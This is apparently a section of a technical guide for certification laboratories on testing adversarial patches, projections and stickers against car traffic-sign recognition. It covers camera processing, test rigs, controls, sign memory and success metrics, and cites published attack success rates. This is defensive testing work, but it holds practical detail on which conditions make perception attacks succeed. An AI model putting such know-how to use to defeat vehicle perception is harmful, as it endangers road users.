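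When a car is moving, a longer camera exposure smears a sign further across the image. Suppose the car drives at 50 km/h and its camera has 30 pixels per degree of view. A sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves about 13 pixels across the image during a 20-millisecond exposure, but less than one pixel during a 1-millisecond exposure. A sign 75 centimetres wide fills about 120 pixels, so the longer exposure would blur away patch details smaller than about a tenth of the sign's width, an effect that a test with a parked car would miss.

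Shorter exposures reduce blur but collect less light, which makes pictures noisier. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* simulates this trade-off and examines its effect on stop-sign detection. Exposure time alone can also determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier with flickering LEDs instead of a patch. They succeeded about 94% of the time at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, and never at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

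Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the pixels around it. This softens fine colour detail and spreads each pixel's noise to its neighbours. Noise reduction then smooths out small random variations and may also smooth out a finely textured patch.

White balance is meant to remove the colour of the light. One simple method assumes that the colours in a picture average out to grey. For example, a grey scene might have red, green and blue values of 0.4 and contain a red patch with values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the patch fills 20% of the picture, the average is 0.42 for red and 0.34 for the other two. The processor multiplies red by 0.34/0.42, or 0.81, and the whole picture turns slightly blue-green. If the patch fills 1% of the picture, the multiplier is 0.99 and the change is too small to notice.

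Car cameras use more elaborate methods, but the example shows how a patch on a small test rig may change the camera's white balance or automatic exposure in a way that it never would on a road. On a small rig, the patch can fill much more of the picture. The largest patches that D'Urso and colleagues tested covered about 14% of the picture at the closest distance, while the whole sign in the exposure example would cover less than 0.2% of an 8-megapixel picture.

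Road scenes can include both a dark tunnel and a bright sky, so many car cameras combine several exposures. Tone mapping then compresses the result into an ordinary brightness range. Some versions adjust each region separately, so a sign's contrast depends on whether it appears against trees or sky. Tone mapping cannot restore areas that have already clipped, as they did in *Breaking the Illusion*.

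Sharpening exaggerates edges and can draw thin light and dark outlines around the shapes in a patch. Image Engineering, a maker of camera-testing equipment, warned in 2018 that sharpening looks good to people but is counterproductive for object detection.

Compression discards fine detail, often more in colour than in brightness. A car may send its model uncompressed pictures while the laboratory's recording of the same run is compressed. A laboratory that runs a reference model on recordings should save them without loss.

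Many models also process a smaller picture than the camera produces. Shrinking a picture from 3,840 to 960 pixels across reduces a 75-centimetre sign 30 metres away from about 43 pixels wide to 11. A patch covering a third of the sign's width is then less than 4 pixels wide, so hardly any of its pattern remains. The method of shrinking matters too, because some software averages neighbouring pixels and some keeps only one pixel in four.

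### Noise from one picture to the next

Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged scene with three cameras. They took four pictures with each camera, 30 seconds apart, and compared each picture with the one before. On average across the cameras, 78% of the pixels had changed.

| Camera | Pixels that changed | Largest change to any pixel (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| ZED2i stereo camera | 89.2% to 89.7% | 45 to 87 |
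| iPhone 16 | 68.3% to 79.2% | 33 to 78 |
| YI dashboard camera | 71.4% to 71.9% | 88 to 125 |
| Average | 78.3% | 75 |

Very little noise is enough to produce the average of 78%. If each colour value varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, 78% of the values will differ between two pictures. If a pixel counts as changed when any of its three colour values differs, even less noise is enough. People would not see such a change, and most patches would still work despite it.

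The largest changes, such as a shift of 125 steps, are far greater than ordinary sensor noise. A slightly misaligned edge, as with the prints, or a flickering lamp could cause a shift that large. The dashboard camera had the largest single changes, although the stereo camera had the most changed pixels.

Biton and colleagues partly blame this noise for their stickers' weakness, but they report no success rate for these pictures, so the measurement does not show how much the noise contributed. Patches computed with expectation over transformation may be less affected, since that method can include simulated noise.

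A more useful test would keep the patched sign still, take a few hundred frames and run the reference model on all of them. If the model's confidence stays far from the detection threshold, noise will not change the result. If it stays close, the model may find the sign in one frame and miss it in the next.

D’Urso and colleagues recorded confidence in every frame for 15 seconds with both car and sign stationary, then reported the average. A laboratory should report the spread as well, because an average of 0.5 could come from a steady 0.5 or from values that jump between 0.1 and 0.9.

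### One patch in front of several cameras

Wei, Wang and colleagues make the most direct comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024). They used two ordinary cameras and four phones to photograph one person carrying a printed patch and another standing nearby without one. They took 20 pictures of each patch with each device over four sessions, and ran the same detector, YOLOv5, on all the pictures. The table gives the attack success rate per picture.

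| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New patch, no simulated processor | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| New patch, random processor settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| New patch, full method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

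The full method trains a neural network to imitate an image signal processor with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. It alternates between 20 steps of improving the patch and 20 steps of searching for the processor settings that weaken it most. Expectation over transformation would instead average over random settings, but random settings did not help on average. The patch succeeded in 68.3% of pictures with random settings, 70.0% with no simulated processor, and 95.8% with the search for the worst settings.

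AdvPatch worked in 7 of 20 pictures taken with the Canon and in none taken with the iPhone, so the choice of camera could have changed a laboratory's verdict on the attack. The exact ranking of the cameras means little, because the numbers are small and pictures from the same session are probably alike. The six cameras also had different lenses and sensors, so the experiment cannot show that their processors caused the differences in results.

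Camera processing sometimes raised attack success in Wei and colleagues' tests, although they describe it as weakening attacks. In digital tests, four simulated processor settings raised AdvPatch's success rate from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%. The success rate of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%, which suggests that some settings made people harder to detect. JPEG compression, which they tried as a defence, raised the success rate of the new patch without a simulated processor from 70.0% to 90.8%. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that more processing gives a safer result, or that it changes the success rates of all patches in the same direction.

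To isolate the processor's effect, an experiment has to keep everything else the same. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) came close to this in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*. They displayed 1,000 pictures on a monitor, captured them with one camera and sent the raw data through four processors. Two were commercial chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali-C71. The other two were simple programs, one that only demosaiced the data and one that also smoothed it with a bilateral filter, which blurs small variations but keeps strong edges. They then labelled the results with a classifier they had trained further on processed pictures.

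They then added faint changes to the raw data, computing them for one processor at a time. In the table, each row is the processor they attacked, and each column is the processor they used.

| Attack computed for | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
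| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

Phan and colleagues counted only pictures that received the attacker's chosen label as successes when the two processors matched, but they counted any wrong label when the processors differed. Even by this easier standard, the attack did much worse on most of the other processors.

They also computed attacks meant to fool one processor but not the others. These worked on the chosen processor in at least 92.2% of pictures and on any other in at most 4.8%. Lenses could make a similar difference. When the same processor was used with two different lenses, an attack succeeded about 90% of the time with the intended lens and less than 10% with the other.

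These results probably exaggerate the differences a printed patch would show. The changes were faint and covered the whole picture, and in the processor tests they never passed through a lens. A bold patch with large shapes should be less fragile. Still, the experiment shows that two cars with the same recognition model need not have the same weakness. If a manufacturer changes the processor or its settings, an old test result may no longer apply.

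Recent work adds little evidence on this point. D'Urso and colleagues used one vehicle camera, and Biton and colleagues tested their stickers with only one of their three cameras. *ISPCloak* (2026) reports that some patch and projected-pattern attacks now include a simulated processor in their optimisation. This is a change in how researchers design attacks and doesn't show how those attacks perform on different car cameras.

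The best reference attack for certification is therefore one that works on many cameras. A patch like AdvPatch would mostly test whether the car's camera suits it. The full method in the first table worked on all six cameras, but it did not simulate exposure time, aperture or sensor sensitivity. It also attacked a person detector whose weights the researchers had.

### A reference camera or the car's own

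If a test body required every laboratory to use one reference camera with locked settings, results would be much easier to compare. But they would apply to a camera that isn't in any vehicle sold to customers, and the experiments above show how misleading that could be.

Testing the production camera with its automatic functions on shows how the actual product performs, but it also lets the camera react to small differences between laboratories. A white wall behind the sign in one laboratory may shorten the exposure, and a dark hedge in another may lengthen it. Locking the exposure may make the two laboratories' results agree, but the tested car would then behave differently from the one on the road.

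Each laboratory should base the verdict on the car's own camera and use the reference camera to check what that camera is shown. Before a session, the laboratory photographs the test article with the reference camera from agreed positions and runs the reference model on the pictures. If two laboratories get the same result from this check but different results with the car, they can rule out many faults in the print and the lighting and examine how the car's camera responded.

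The laboratory should remove variation that comes from the rig and keep variation that comes from the product:

| Source of variation | Belongs to | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, gain, focus and white balance of the reference camera | Rig | Lock them and record the values |
| Automatic exposure and white balance of the car's camera | Product | Leave them on and log their values if the manufacturer gives access |
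| Background behind the sign | Rig | Use the same background, out to an agreed width |
| Dirt or water on the windscreen | Rig | Clean the glass before each session |
| Blur and distortion from the windscreen | Product | Keep the original glass and the factory calibration |
| Air temperature, which affects sensor noise | Rig | Stay within an agreed range and let the camera warm up |
| Processor settings and software version | Product | Record them, and test again after a relevant update |
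| Differences between two cameras of the same model | Product | Test more than one unit |

Automatic functions also depend on earlier frames. If a car has just left a dark garage, its camera may still be using a long exposure when the sign first comes into view. Each run should therefore start from the same place, after the same waiting time, with the camera facing the same scene. If the manufacturer's system gives no access to exposure values, the laboratory can at least film the approach with the reference camera and check that the scene's brightness changed the same way each time.

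### Measuring what a camera does

A description such as "an 8-megapixel camera" is not enough for another laboratory to find an equivalent one. The laboratory needs to measure tone response, sharpness, noise and colour error. It can measure these fully on the reference camera, but for the production camera it needs the manufacturer to supply pictures from the point just before the recognition model.

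Tone response is the relation between the luminance of an area and the pixel value the camera records for it. The laboratory photographs a row of grey patches of known luminance and plots the pixel values against the luminances. A flat section at the top of the curve means the camera is clipping. ISO calls this relation the opto-electronic conversion function and covers it in ISO 14524. The 2009 edition still applies, and a committee is reviewing a draft of its replacement.

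The laboratory measures sharpness using the spatial frequency response, which is the fraction of contrast that remains in the picture for patterns of increasing fineness. If stripes with 80% contrast on the chart have 40% in the picture, the response at that fineness is 50%. With 30 pixels per degree, one pixel covers about 5.8 millimetres of a sign 10 metres away. Light and dark patch elements 10 millimetres wide then repeat every 3.4 pixels, so the response at 0.29 cycles per pixel shows how much of their contrast will remain.

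ISO (2024) describes methods for measuring a camera's spatial frequency response (SFR) in ISO 12233:2024, the standard's fifth edition. ANSI, the American standards institute, quotes the 2023 edition as finding "no single SFR for today's digital cameras". ANSI explains that processing in the camera can make measurements from charts with sharp edges differ from those with smooth waves. If this difference grows after a software update, a test laboratory can infer that the manufacturer has probably changed the sharpening.

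The chart can interfere with the camera's automatic functions too. According to Image Engineering, the white background of an older ISO 12233 chart interfered with automatic exposure, and its high-contrast shapes triggered sharpening. The laboratory should therefore add some edges to the grey patches beside the sign and repeat the measurements in the actual test scene.

To measure noise, the laboratory photographs an evenly lit grey surface many times and calculates how much each pixel varies. The European machine-vision association's standard, EMVA 1288, covers this measurement for sensors and cameras, and the current Release 4.0 is free (EMVA, 2021). Earlier releases assumed that output rises in proportion to light and that the camera does not process the data. Jähne's *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras using Release 4* explains that these assumptions no longer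 hold for many cameras, so the new release adds a more general method.

IEEE approved a standard for car cameras, IEEE 2020-2024, in December 2024 and published it in March 2025 (IEEE, 2025). IEEE Standards Association's *P2020* lists safety certification bodies among the standard's intended users. According to Image Engineering's *Automotive Image Quality*, its measures include dynamic range, flare, noise, flicker, spatial frequency response and how accurately the camera transfers contrast. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (2022) describes how the working group adapted older noise tests to fisheye lenses, high dynamic range and extreme temperatures.

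Imatest, a testing company that helped to write the standard, lists its seven performance indicators in *IEEE 2020-2024 standard*. Colour is not one of them, which leaves a gap for patch tests. IEEE has authorised a further project under the standard's title whose scope includes colour. Until that produces a new edition, a laboratory can photograph a chart of known colours under the test lamps and report the Delta E 2000 for each. ISO 17321-1 gives a more thorough procedure for digital still cameras.

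Colour separation may be a better measure than colour accuracy for this purpose, because a patch can survive a shift in all its colours if they remain distinct from each other. *Automotive Image Quality Concepts for the next SAE levels* (Geese, 2020) examines colour separation at several stages of the camera's processing. A laboratory could apply the same idea to the main colours of its patch by checking whether any two that differ on paper become indistinguishable in the camera's image.

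Two cameras could match on all these measurements and still lead to different verdicts. *ISP Tuning for Improved Image Quality in Machine Vision* (2024) studies how sharpness and contrast accuracy relate to the detection of ordinary objects, but a patch may exploit details that hardly affect ordinary detection. The laboratories would have to show the same test article to two cameras with similar measurements and compare the model's output.

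### Screens, projectors and injected pictures

Printing a new article for every patch is slow, so some researchers replace the print with something they can change in seconds. Each substitute leaves out some of the steps between the master file and the model.

Displaying the patch on a screen removes the effects of the printer and the mounting, and much of the effect of the lamps. Phan and colleagues used a screen so they could capture thousands of pictures automatically. But the screen's pixel grid can form false patterns with the camera's, and its refresh can cause flicker at short exposures. A screen also makes colours from three narrow bands of light, so metamerism is likely. A typical desktop monitor reaches around 350 cd/m², while white paper reaches about 7,000 on a sunny afternoon, so a screen cannot test how the camera handles a sunlit patch.

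Projectors put the pattern on a real sign and keep its shape and position in the scene, but they can only add light. If the room supplies 500 lux and the projector adds up to 2,000, the brightest part of a pattern on a white surface is 5 times as bright as the darkest. In sunlight of 27,500 lux, the same projector gives a ratio of only 1.07. Biton and colleagues found that their projected patches worked better on lighter surfaces and with stronger projectors, which is consistent with this calculation. An attack may therefore have little effect because the projector is too weak, not because the car is resistant.

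Image injection removes the scene by sending picture data straight into the vehicle's computer. If the laboratory injects raw data, the image signal processor still runs, but the lens and sensor are bypassed. If it injects processed pictures, the processor is bypassed too. Injecting raw data also breaks the link between automatic exposure and the picture, so the processor may request a shorter exposure, but a recorded picture will not get darker unless the laboratory simulates the response.

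| Method | What it bypasses | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Ink, paper, mounting, reflected light | Comparing many patches on one camera |
| Projector | Ink, paper and mounting | Trying patterns on a real sign in dim light |
| Raw-data injection | Everything up to and including the sensor | Finding out what the processor does to a patch |
| Finished-picture injection | Everything before the recognition model | Checking the model's response to identical input |

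Injection is by far the easiest method to reproduce, because two laboratories can inject exactly the same file. It also allows a wider range of views than most laboratories could photograph. Yuan and Zhang, for example, reconstruct real scenes digitally and move a virtual camera around a fixed patch. However, a car could pass every injected test and still fail on the road because of its lens or exposure, or it could fail an injected test because of a pattern that its real camera would have blurred away.

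Injection is most useful for finding out why two laboratories got different results. Suppose a patch hides a sign from the car in one laboratory but not in the other. If the manufacturer allows it, each laboratory can record the raw data from its runs and send it to the other for injection. If each recording gives its original result on both cars, the difference arose in the scene, the lens or the sensor. If the same recording gives different results on the two cars, the laboratories should compare software versions and processor settings before they print another patch.

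## Running the trials and deciding what counts as success

When a car approaches a patched stop sign and its dashboard doesn't show the sign, the patch's pattern may have fooled the recognition model. But the car might have missed a clean sign in the same spot too, or any sticker of that size might have hidden too much of the sign. A laboratory can attribute the failure to the pattern only if it has tested these other explanations in the same session.

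### A test session in order

1. Drive past the empty post. If the car displays a sign, it is using map data or remembering an earlier run, and the laboratory has to fix this before going on.
2. Run the unaltered sign several times. A patch cannot hide a sign that the car misses anyway.
3. Divide the main runs into blocks. Each block has one run with the unaltered sign, one with a blank patch, one with a random pattern in the adversarial patch's colours and one with the adversarial patch. Shuffle the order within each block. If all the adversarial runs came last, a lower sun or a dirtier windscreen could look like an effect of the pattern.
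4. Reset the car before every run. Clear its sign memory, return to the same starting point and wait the same time.
5. Log every run, including aborted ones. Film the dashboard, and record the car's position, its speed and the light. Film the sign with the reference camera as well, so that the reference model can confirm that the patch was working that day.
6. Repeat the unaltered sign at the end, exactly as in step 2. If the car now recognises it less reliably, conditions have drifted and the laboratory should repeat the session.

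The blank patch shows whether covering that part of the sign is enough to hide it, and the random pattern shows whether any busy, colourful print would have the same effect. Both need to match the adversarial patch in size, material and position. Whoever scores the runs should work from the dashboard video without knowing which version of the sign was on the post.

Wang and colleagues averaged about three minutes a run in their car tests. At that pace, a session of ten blocks of four runs would take two hours, long enough for the sun to move noticeably.

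Shuffling also means changing the test article between runs, which can shift its position. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, could not put their test objects back in exactly the same place, so they ran all the conditions for each object in sequence without touching it. That kept the position constant, but any drift over time could be mistaken for an effect of the attack. A track laboratory can shuffle runs without shifting the sign by preparing a complete sign for each article and hanging it on a bracket with locating pins.

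### What a plain sticker can do

Nichols and Jasper's results show why a test needs unoptimised controls. They projected light onto toy figures and photographed them with a webcam. A classifier gave a toy airplane an average score of 1.000 with no added light and 0.133 under an optimised light pattern. Plain white light lowered the score to 0.151, and white light with a randomly placed coloured square lowered it to 0.113, so optimising the pattern achieved almost nothing for that toy.

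Covering a sign can have a similar effect. In the braking tests that *RACF* (2026) describes, success depended mainly on how much of the stop sign the patch covered, and the strong attack covered 90% to 100% of it. A blank sheet of that size would probably hide the sign too. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) examines how apparently ordinary fallen leaves can make a classifier misread street signs.

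*The Translucent Patch* (2020) used controls to separate the effect of a working pattern from simple obstruction. With the paper's small transparent sticker on the camera lens, a detector missed 42.27% of stop signs but still found nearly 80% of other objects. A random sticker hid too few stop signs, while solid-coloured stickers also hid the other objects, much as covering the lens would.

The controls must be run on the system under test, because a result from another model may not carry over. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes a patch on a pedestrian meant to make a driving system report a stop sign. On the model used to develop the attack, the patch worked and an ordinary picture of a camellia did not. But the driving system reported more stop signs than pedestrians with either picture. It never stopped for a false sign in ten runs, so the verdict would also have depended on whether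 the test counted detections or stops.

### The rail rig

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, built one of the first rigs to separate the effect of a patch from the effect of the scene. They fixed a camera to a platform on a rail about 2.1 metres long and locked its focus, exposure and white balance. A sheet of Plexiglas 13 cm in front of the camera held the patches, and a green vase stood behind it. A lamp above the camera held either a 390-lumen halogen bulb or a 450-lumen LED.

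They tested three adversarial patches, already printed on office paper, and a plain white square, all 5 cm across. They placed the vase at five distances from the Plexiglas, from 2.5 to 51 cm, either in the centre or slightly to the right. They used each of two bulbs at every position, which made 20 conditions. They recorded the vase without a patch first, left each patch untouched while they changed the bulb, and let the bulb warm up for 30 seconds. Then they took 500 frames and ran YOLOv2 on each.

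The table shows a few of the results, as the number of frames in which YOLOv2 found the vase.

| Bulb, position and distance | No patch | Best adversarial patch | White square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen, centre, 13 cm | 404 | 20 | 500 |
| LED, centre, 13 cm | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| LED, centre, 25 cm | 500 | 27 | 456 |
| LED, right, 25 cm | Not measured | 500 | 500 |
| LED, centre, 51 cm | 500 | 0 | 0 |

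At 13 cm, the best patch almost always hid the vase under the halogen bulb and never did under the LED. At 25 cm under the LED, moving the vase slightly to the right made the patch useless. The bulbs differed in both brightness and colour, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

At the greatest distance, the white square worked as well as the adversarial patch. The vase was five times as far from the camera as the patch was, so a 5 cm square blocked the view of an area about 25 cm wide. This suggests that both worked simply by covering the vase, as Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero also suspected.

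To account for such effects, they subtracted the detections with a patch from those without one:

$$S(P,E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{f_{\emptyset,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}$$

*E* is the set of conditions, *n* the number of frames in each, *f*<sub>∅,e</sub> the number of detections without a patch in condition *e*, and *f*<sub>P,e</sub> the number with patch *P*. A score of 1 means the detector always found the bare vase and never found it with the patch. A negative score means the patch helped the detector.

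The three adversarial patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135. A square of plain white paper scored 0.241, which was higher than one of the adversarial patches and 45% of the best patch's score. YOLOv2 detected the bare vase in only 78% of frames, so even a perfect patch could not have scored above 0.78. None of the four scores differed significantly from zero.

The rig had weaknesses that a certification laboratory should avoid. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero never recorded the bare vase in the right-hand position and reused the central baseline instead. They also counted detections rather than frames with a detection, and in one condition the detector found the same vase twice in nearly every frame, giving 955 detections in 500 frames. Counting each frame once would raise that patch's score from 0.424 to about 0.47. Taking 500 frames of a motionless scene added little information, since 53 of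 the 80 counts with a patch or white square were exactly 0 or 500.

### Baselines from every position

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, had already solved the problem of the missing baseline. They displayed about 1,500 altered speed signs on a television, 7 to 15 metres from a camera, and also photographed the clean version of each sign from every position. Like Eykholt and colleagues, they counted only the positions from which the classifier read the clean sign correctly. *The Outline of Deception* reports that all four of its models passed a check on the clean signs under the same shooting conditions.

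The success rate can depend on the formula used. Suppose a model recognises the clean sign from 80 of 100 positions. With the patch attached, it recognises the sign from only 20 of those 80 and from none of the others. Morgulis and colleagues' method gives 60/80, or 75%, while dividing the drop in detections by all positions gives (80 − 20)/100, or 60%. A laboratory should publish the counts so that others can calculate either figure.

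The screen-and-cut-out rig in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* extended this kind of test to distances of 2 to 9 metres and angles up to 45 degrees to either side. It used a black screen and random noise as controls. Patches generally became weaker with distance, but with large, irregular jumps, even though the screen kept their position and size fixed. People also became harder to detect with distance without an adversarial patch, so a raw success rate would have overstated the patches' effect at long range.

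Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one, separately for each range of distance and angle, and call the result the attack gain. A single average can also hide errors in a simulation. Their digital reconstruction of the scenes predicted an overall success rate of 45.96%, close to the 45.26% they measured with printed patches, but only because errors in different positions cancelled out. Beyond 3 metres and nearly straight ahead, it predicted 42.17%, while the printed patches reached only 24.70%. A simpler method, pasting the patch into pictures, predicted 59.85% for close views from the side, where the printed patches almost never worked.

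### How precisely to place the sign

A simple formula gives the width of a patch in the camera's picture:

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

*W* is the patch's real width, *Z* its distance and *f* the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 20 cm patch at 20 metres spans 2,000 × 0.2 / 20 = 20 pixels. The table shows the effect of placing the camera 50 cm too close.

| Intended distance | Patch width | Width when 50 cm too close | Error |
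|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 80 pixels | 89 pixels | 11% |
| 10 m | 40 pixels | 42 pixels | 5% |
| 20 m | 20 pixels | 20.5 pixels | 3% |
| 30 m | 13.3 pixels | 13.6 pixels | 2% |

The same error matters more at close range, so the tolerance should be a percentage of the distance.

The sideways error caused by a wrong bearing grows with distance. If a sign 10 metres away is set up with its bearing off by 2 degrees, it ends up 10 × tan 2°, or 35 cm, to one side. In the picture it moves by 70 pixels, nearly twice the width of the patch. Measuring the sideways distance with a tape is better than using an angle gauge, since an error of 5 cm at 10 metres is only 0.3 degrees. Turning the sign on its post has less effect on the patch's shape, because a 10-degree turn narrows it by only 1.5%, but it can add glare.

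A moving car adds an error that careful placement cannot remove. At 50 km/h, a camera taking 30 frames a second moves 46 cm between frames, so it will photograph the sign from slightly different points on two runs even if the driver repeats the approach perfectly.

On a rig, a laboratory could start with tolerances of 1% in distance and 5 cm sideways at 10 metres. On a track, 10 cm sideways and 1 km/h in speed may be more realistic. These values are guesses, and the laboratory should check them by moving the camera to the edge of each tolerance and seeing whether the reference model's result changes.

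### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues parked four production cars in front of a roadside sign, showed it for 1 or 3 seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove each car past the place where the sign had been. They tried each combination three times. Three of the models kept the sign in memory in every run, even after 60 seconds, but the fourth, which recognised only stop signs, never did.

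Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, usually keeps a lost object for at most 3 seconds. The three cars seem to have also stored the sign's location and cleared it only after passing that point. They always stored a sign within one second and still had it after 60 seconds, so the experiment does not show the minimum time needed to store a sign or the maximum time the cars can keep it.

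Memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there. Divide the car's approach into *m* moments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let *f<sub>j</sub>* be the chance that the attack works at moment *j*. If a hiding attack fails even once, the car stores the real sign, so the attack has to work at every moment. If the moments are independent, the chance of that is

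$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

An appearing attack needs to work only once, because the car then stores the false sign. It fails only if it fails at every moment:

$$P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

A patch that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second succeeds in 50% of frames. As a hiding attack, it succeeds in 0 × 1 = 0% of runs, because the car has already stored the sign by the second half. As an appearing attack, it succeeds in 1 − (1 × 0) = 100% of runs.

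*AdROD* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an outdoor test. A camera on a vehicle approached a patched stop sign from 20 metres, and the patch had no effect on an ordinary YOLO detector until frame 126. A car with sign memory would probably have stored the sign by then.

### From frames to runs

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into an estimate that laboratories can calculate from ordinary frame counts:

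$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here *d* is the distance from which the model recognises a clean sign, *n* the number of equal distance bands, *f<sub>i</sub>* the success rate in band *i*, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time the car needs to store a sign. The exponent is the number of storage moments in each band. The final result is the average over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table shows results for the three rebuilt hiding attacks, each tested on the model used to compute the attack.

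| Attack | Frames in which it hid the sign | Weakest 5-metre band | Estimated successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

One weak band is enough to make a hiding attack fail. Measuring success per run instead of per frame also reverses the ranking of SIB's hiding and appearing versions. The hiding version had about three times the frame success rate of the appearing version, but its estimated success rate per run was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version.

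These estimates depend heavily on the storage time, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. For RP2 at 30 mph, with *d* at 30 metres, the formula gives about 2% if the storage time is half a second and 15% if it is a full second.

They also depend on speed. A car approaching at 5 mph takes six times as long as one at 30 mph, so it has six times as many chances to store the sign. If an attack works 90% of the time in every band and the car needs one second, the formula gives a success rate of 79% at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. Wang and colleagues drove the production cars at 5 mph for safety, so the cars may have looked more resistant in their tests than they would be at normal road speeds.

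The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that moments are independent. A patch that hides the sign throughout half the runs and never in the other half also works in 50% of frames, but succeeds in 50% of runs. If the success rate is 50% at every moment, the true rate per run could be anywhere from 0% to 50% for hiding and from 50% to 100% for appearing. Frames from one run share the same print, light and path, so they probably tend to succeed or fail together.

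Sign memory also does not fully explain why most of the 30 combinations failed. The car without it resisted all six patches it faced, and both successful patches worked on a car with memory. The counting rule may have had a similar effect on the car without memory, if displaying the sign briefly at any point in the approach counted as recognising it.

A certification test should therefore count whole runs on the actual car. Frame counts from the reference camera still help in finding the distance at which a patch stopped working, but a formula based on them is a poor substitute for driving the car past the sign.

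### Defining success before the first run

The laboratory has to decide when the car needs to display the sign. A stop sign should appear on the display before the car reaches it. But the three cars that recognised speed limits displayed a new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign, since the limit starts there. An observer who stopped watching at the sign would wrongly count those runs as successful attacks. In *RACF*'s braking tests, late braking counted as a failure even if the vehicle eventually stopped.

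Testers also need a rule for scoring unexpected reactions. Morgulis and colleagues placed printed speed signs around a test track and drove a production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h, recording the recognition system's output from the car's internal data network. The system sometimes read the correct speed, sometimes read the speed the attacker intended, sometimes did not react, and sometimes froze for about a minute.

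The testers counted a freeze as a successful attack but no reaction as a failed one, because ignoring an altered sign can be a valid defence. By this rule, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The rule would be wrong for a test of hiding attacks, because a driver who gets no speed limit has lost the information the system should provide. A freeze could also spoil the next run if the laboratory started that run too soon.

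When an attack changes one sign into another, the laboratory also needs to check whether the car keeps the first sign it stores or overwrites it with later readings. It can do this by showing the car two different clean signs in the same place, one after the other. If the car keeps the first sign, the most distant successful reading decides the result. If it overwrites earlier readings, the closest reading decides the result for a speed limit.

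### Ten runs per scenario

In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign, an appearing attack that hides its pattern in natural-looking pictures. They used two production cars on a sunny afternoon. One attack was meant to make the car detect a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and the other a children-crossing sign. They placed the pictures either directly in front of the car or to one side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. An experimenter in the back seat watched the dashboard and central display and counted a success if the false sign appeared.

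After each run, the researchers moved the car away from the test site and made sure its memory was clear before starting again. Without this step, one successful run could make the next nine look successful too. In a hiding test, a car that remembered the clean sign from an earlier run would instead seem to resist the patch.

The attack succeeded in 97% of runs, which is strong evidence that it works on these cars. This does not contradict the low success rates that Wang and colleagues found for hiding attacks, because an appearing attack has to fool the car only once per approach. Ten runs cannot give a rate of 97%, so the figure must combine several scenarios, and readers would need the count for each to know where the failures occurred. The description of the car tests also doesn't mention any runs with an ordinary picture of the same size. A false 5 km/h sign is unlikely to appear by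 chance, but such a control would have shown whether the cars also misread harmless pictures in a similar style.

### What to report

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, argues that success in single frames is not enough and that tests should cover persistence over time and differences in camera and distance. The data archive for *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, the 2026 study of printed roof decals, includes the individual results behind every reported rate, along with the images from the physical tests. For a vehicle test, a second laboratory would need at least the following:

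- the car's model, software version and active functions
- the identity of every test and control article, its size and position, and how much of the sign it covers
- the car's speed and path, the sign's position, and the measured errors in each
- the light and camera records for every run
- the order of the runs, with start times and the random seed used to shuffle them
- the method for clearing the car's memory, and the results with the empty post
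- the definition of success, written before the first run, including when the driver needs the information and how to count late displays, missing displays and freezes
- the number of successes and the total number of runs for each article, sign and car, with frame counts kept separate
- the reference model's results by distance and angle, for the adversarial patch and all the controls
- the results with the unaltered sign at the beginning and end of the session
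- every discarded or repeated run, with the reason
- the original videos and logs

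## Estimating uncertainty within and between laboratories

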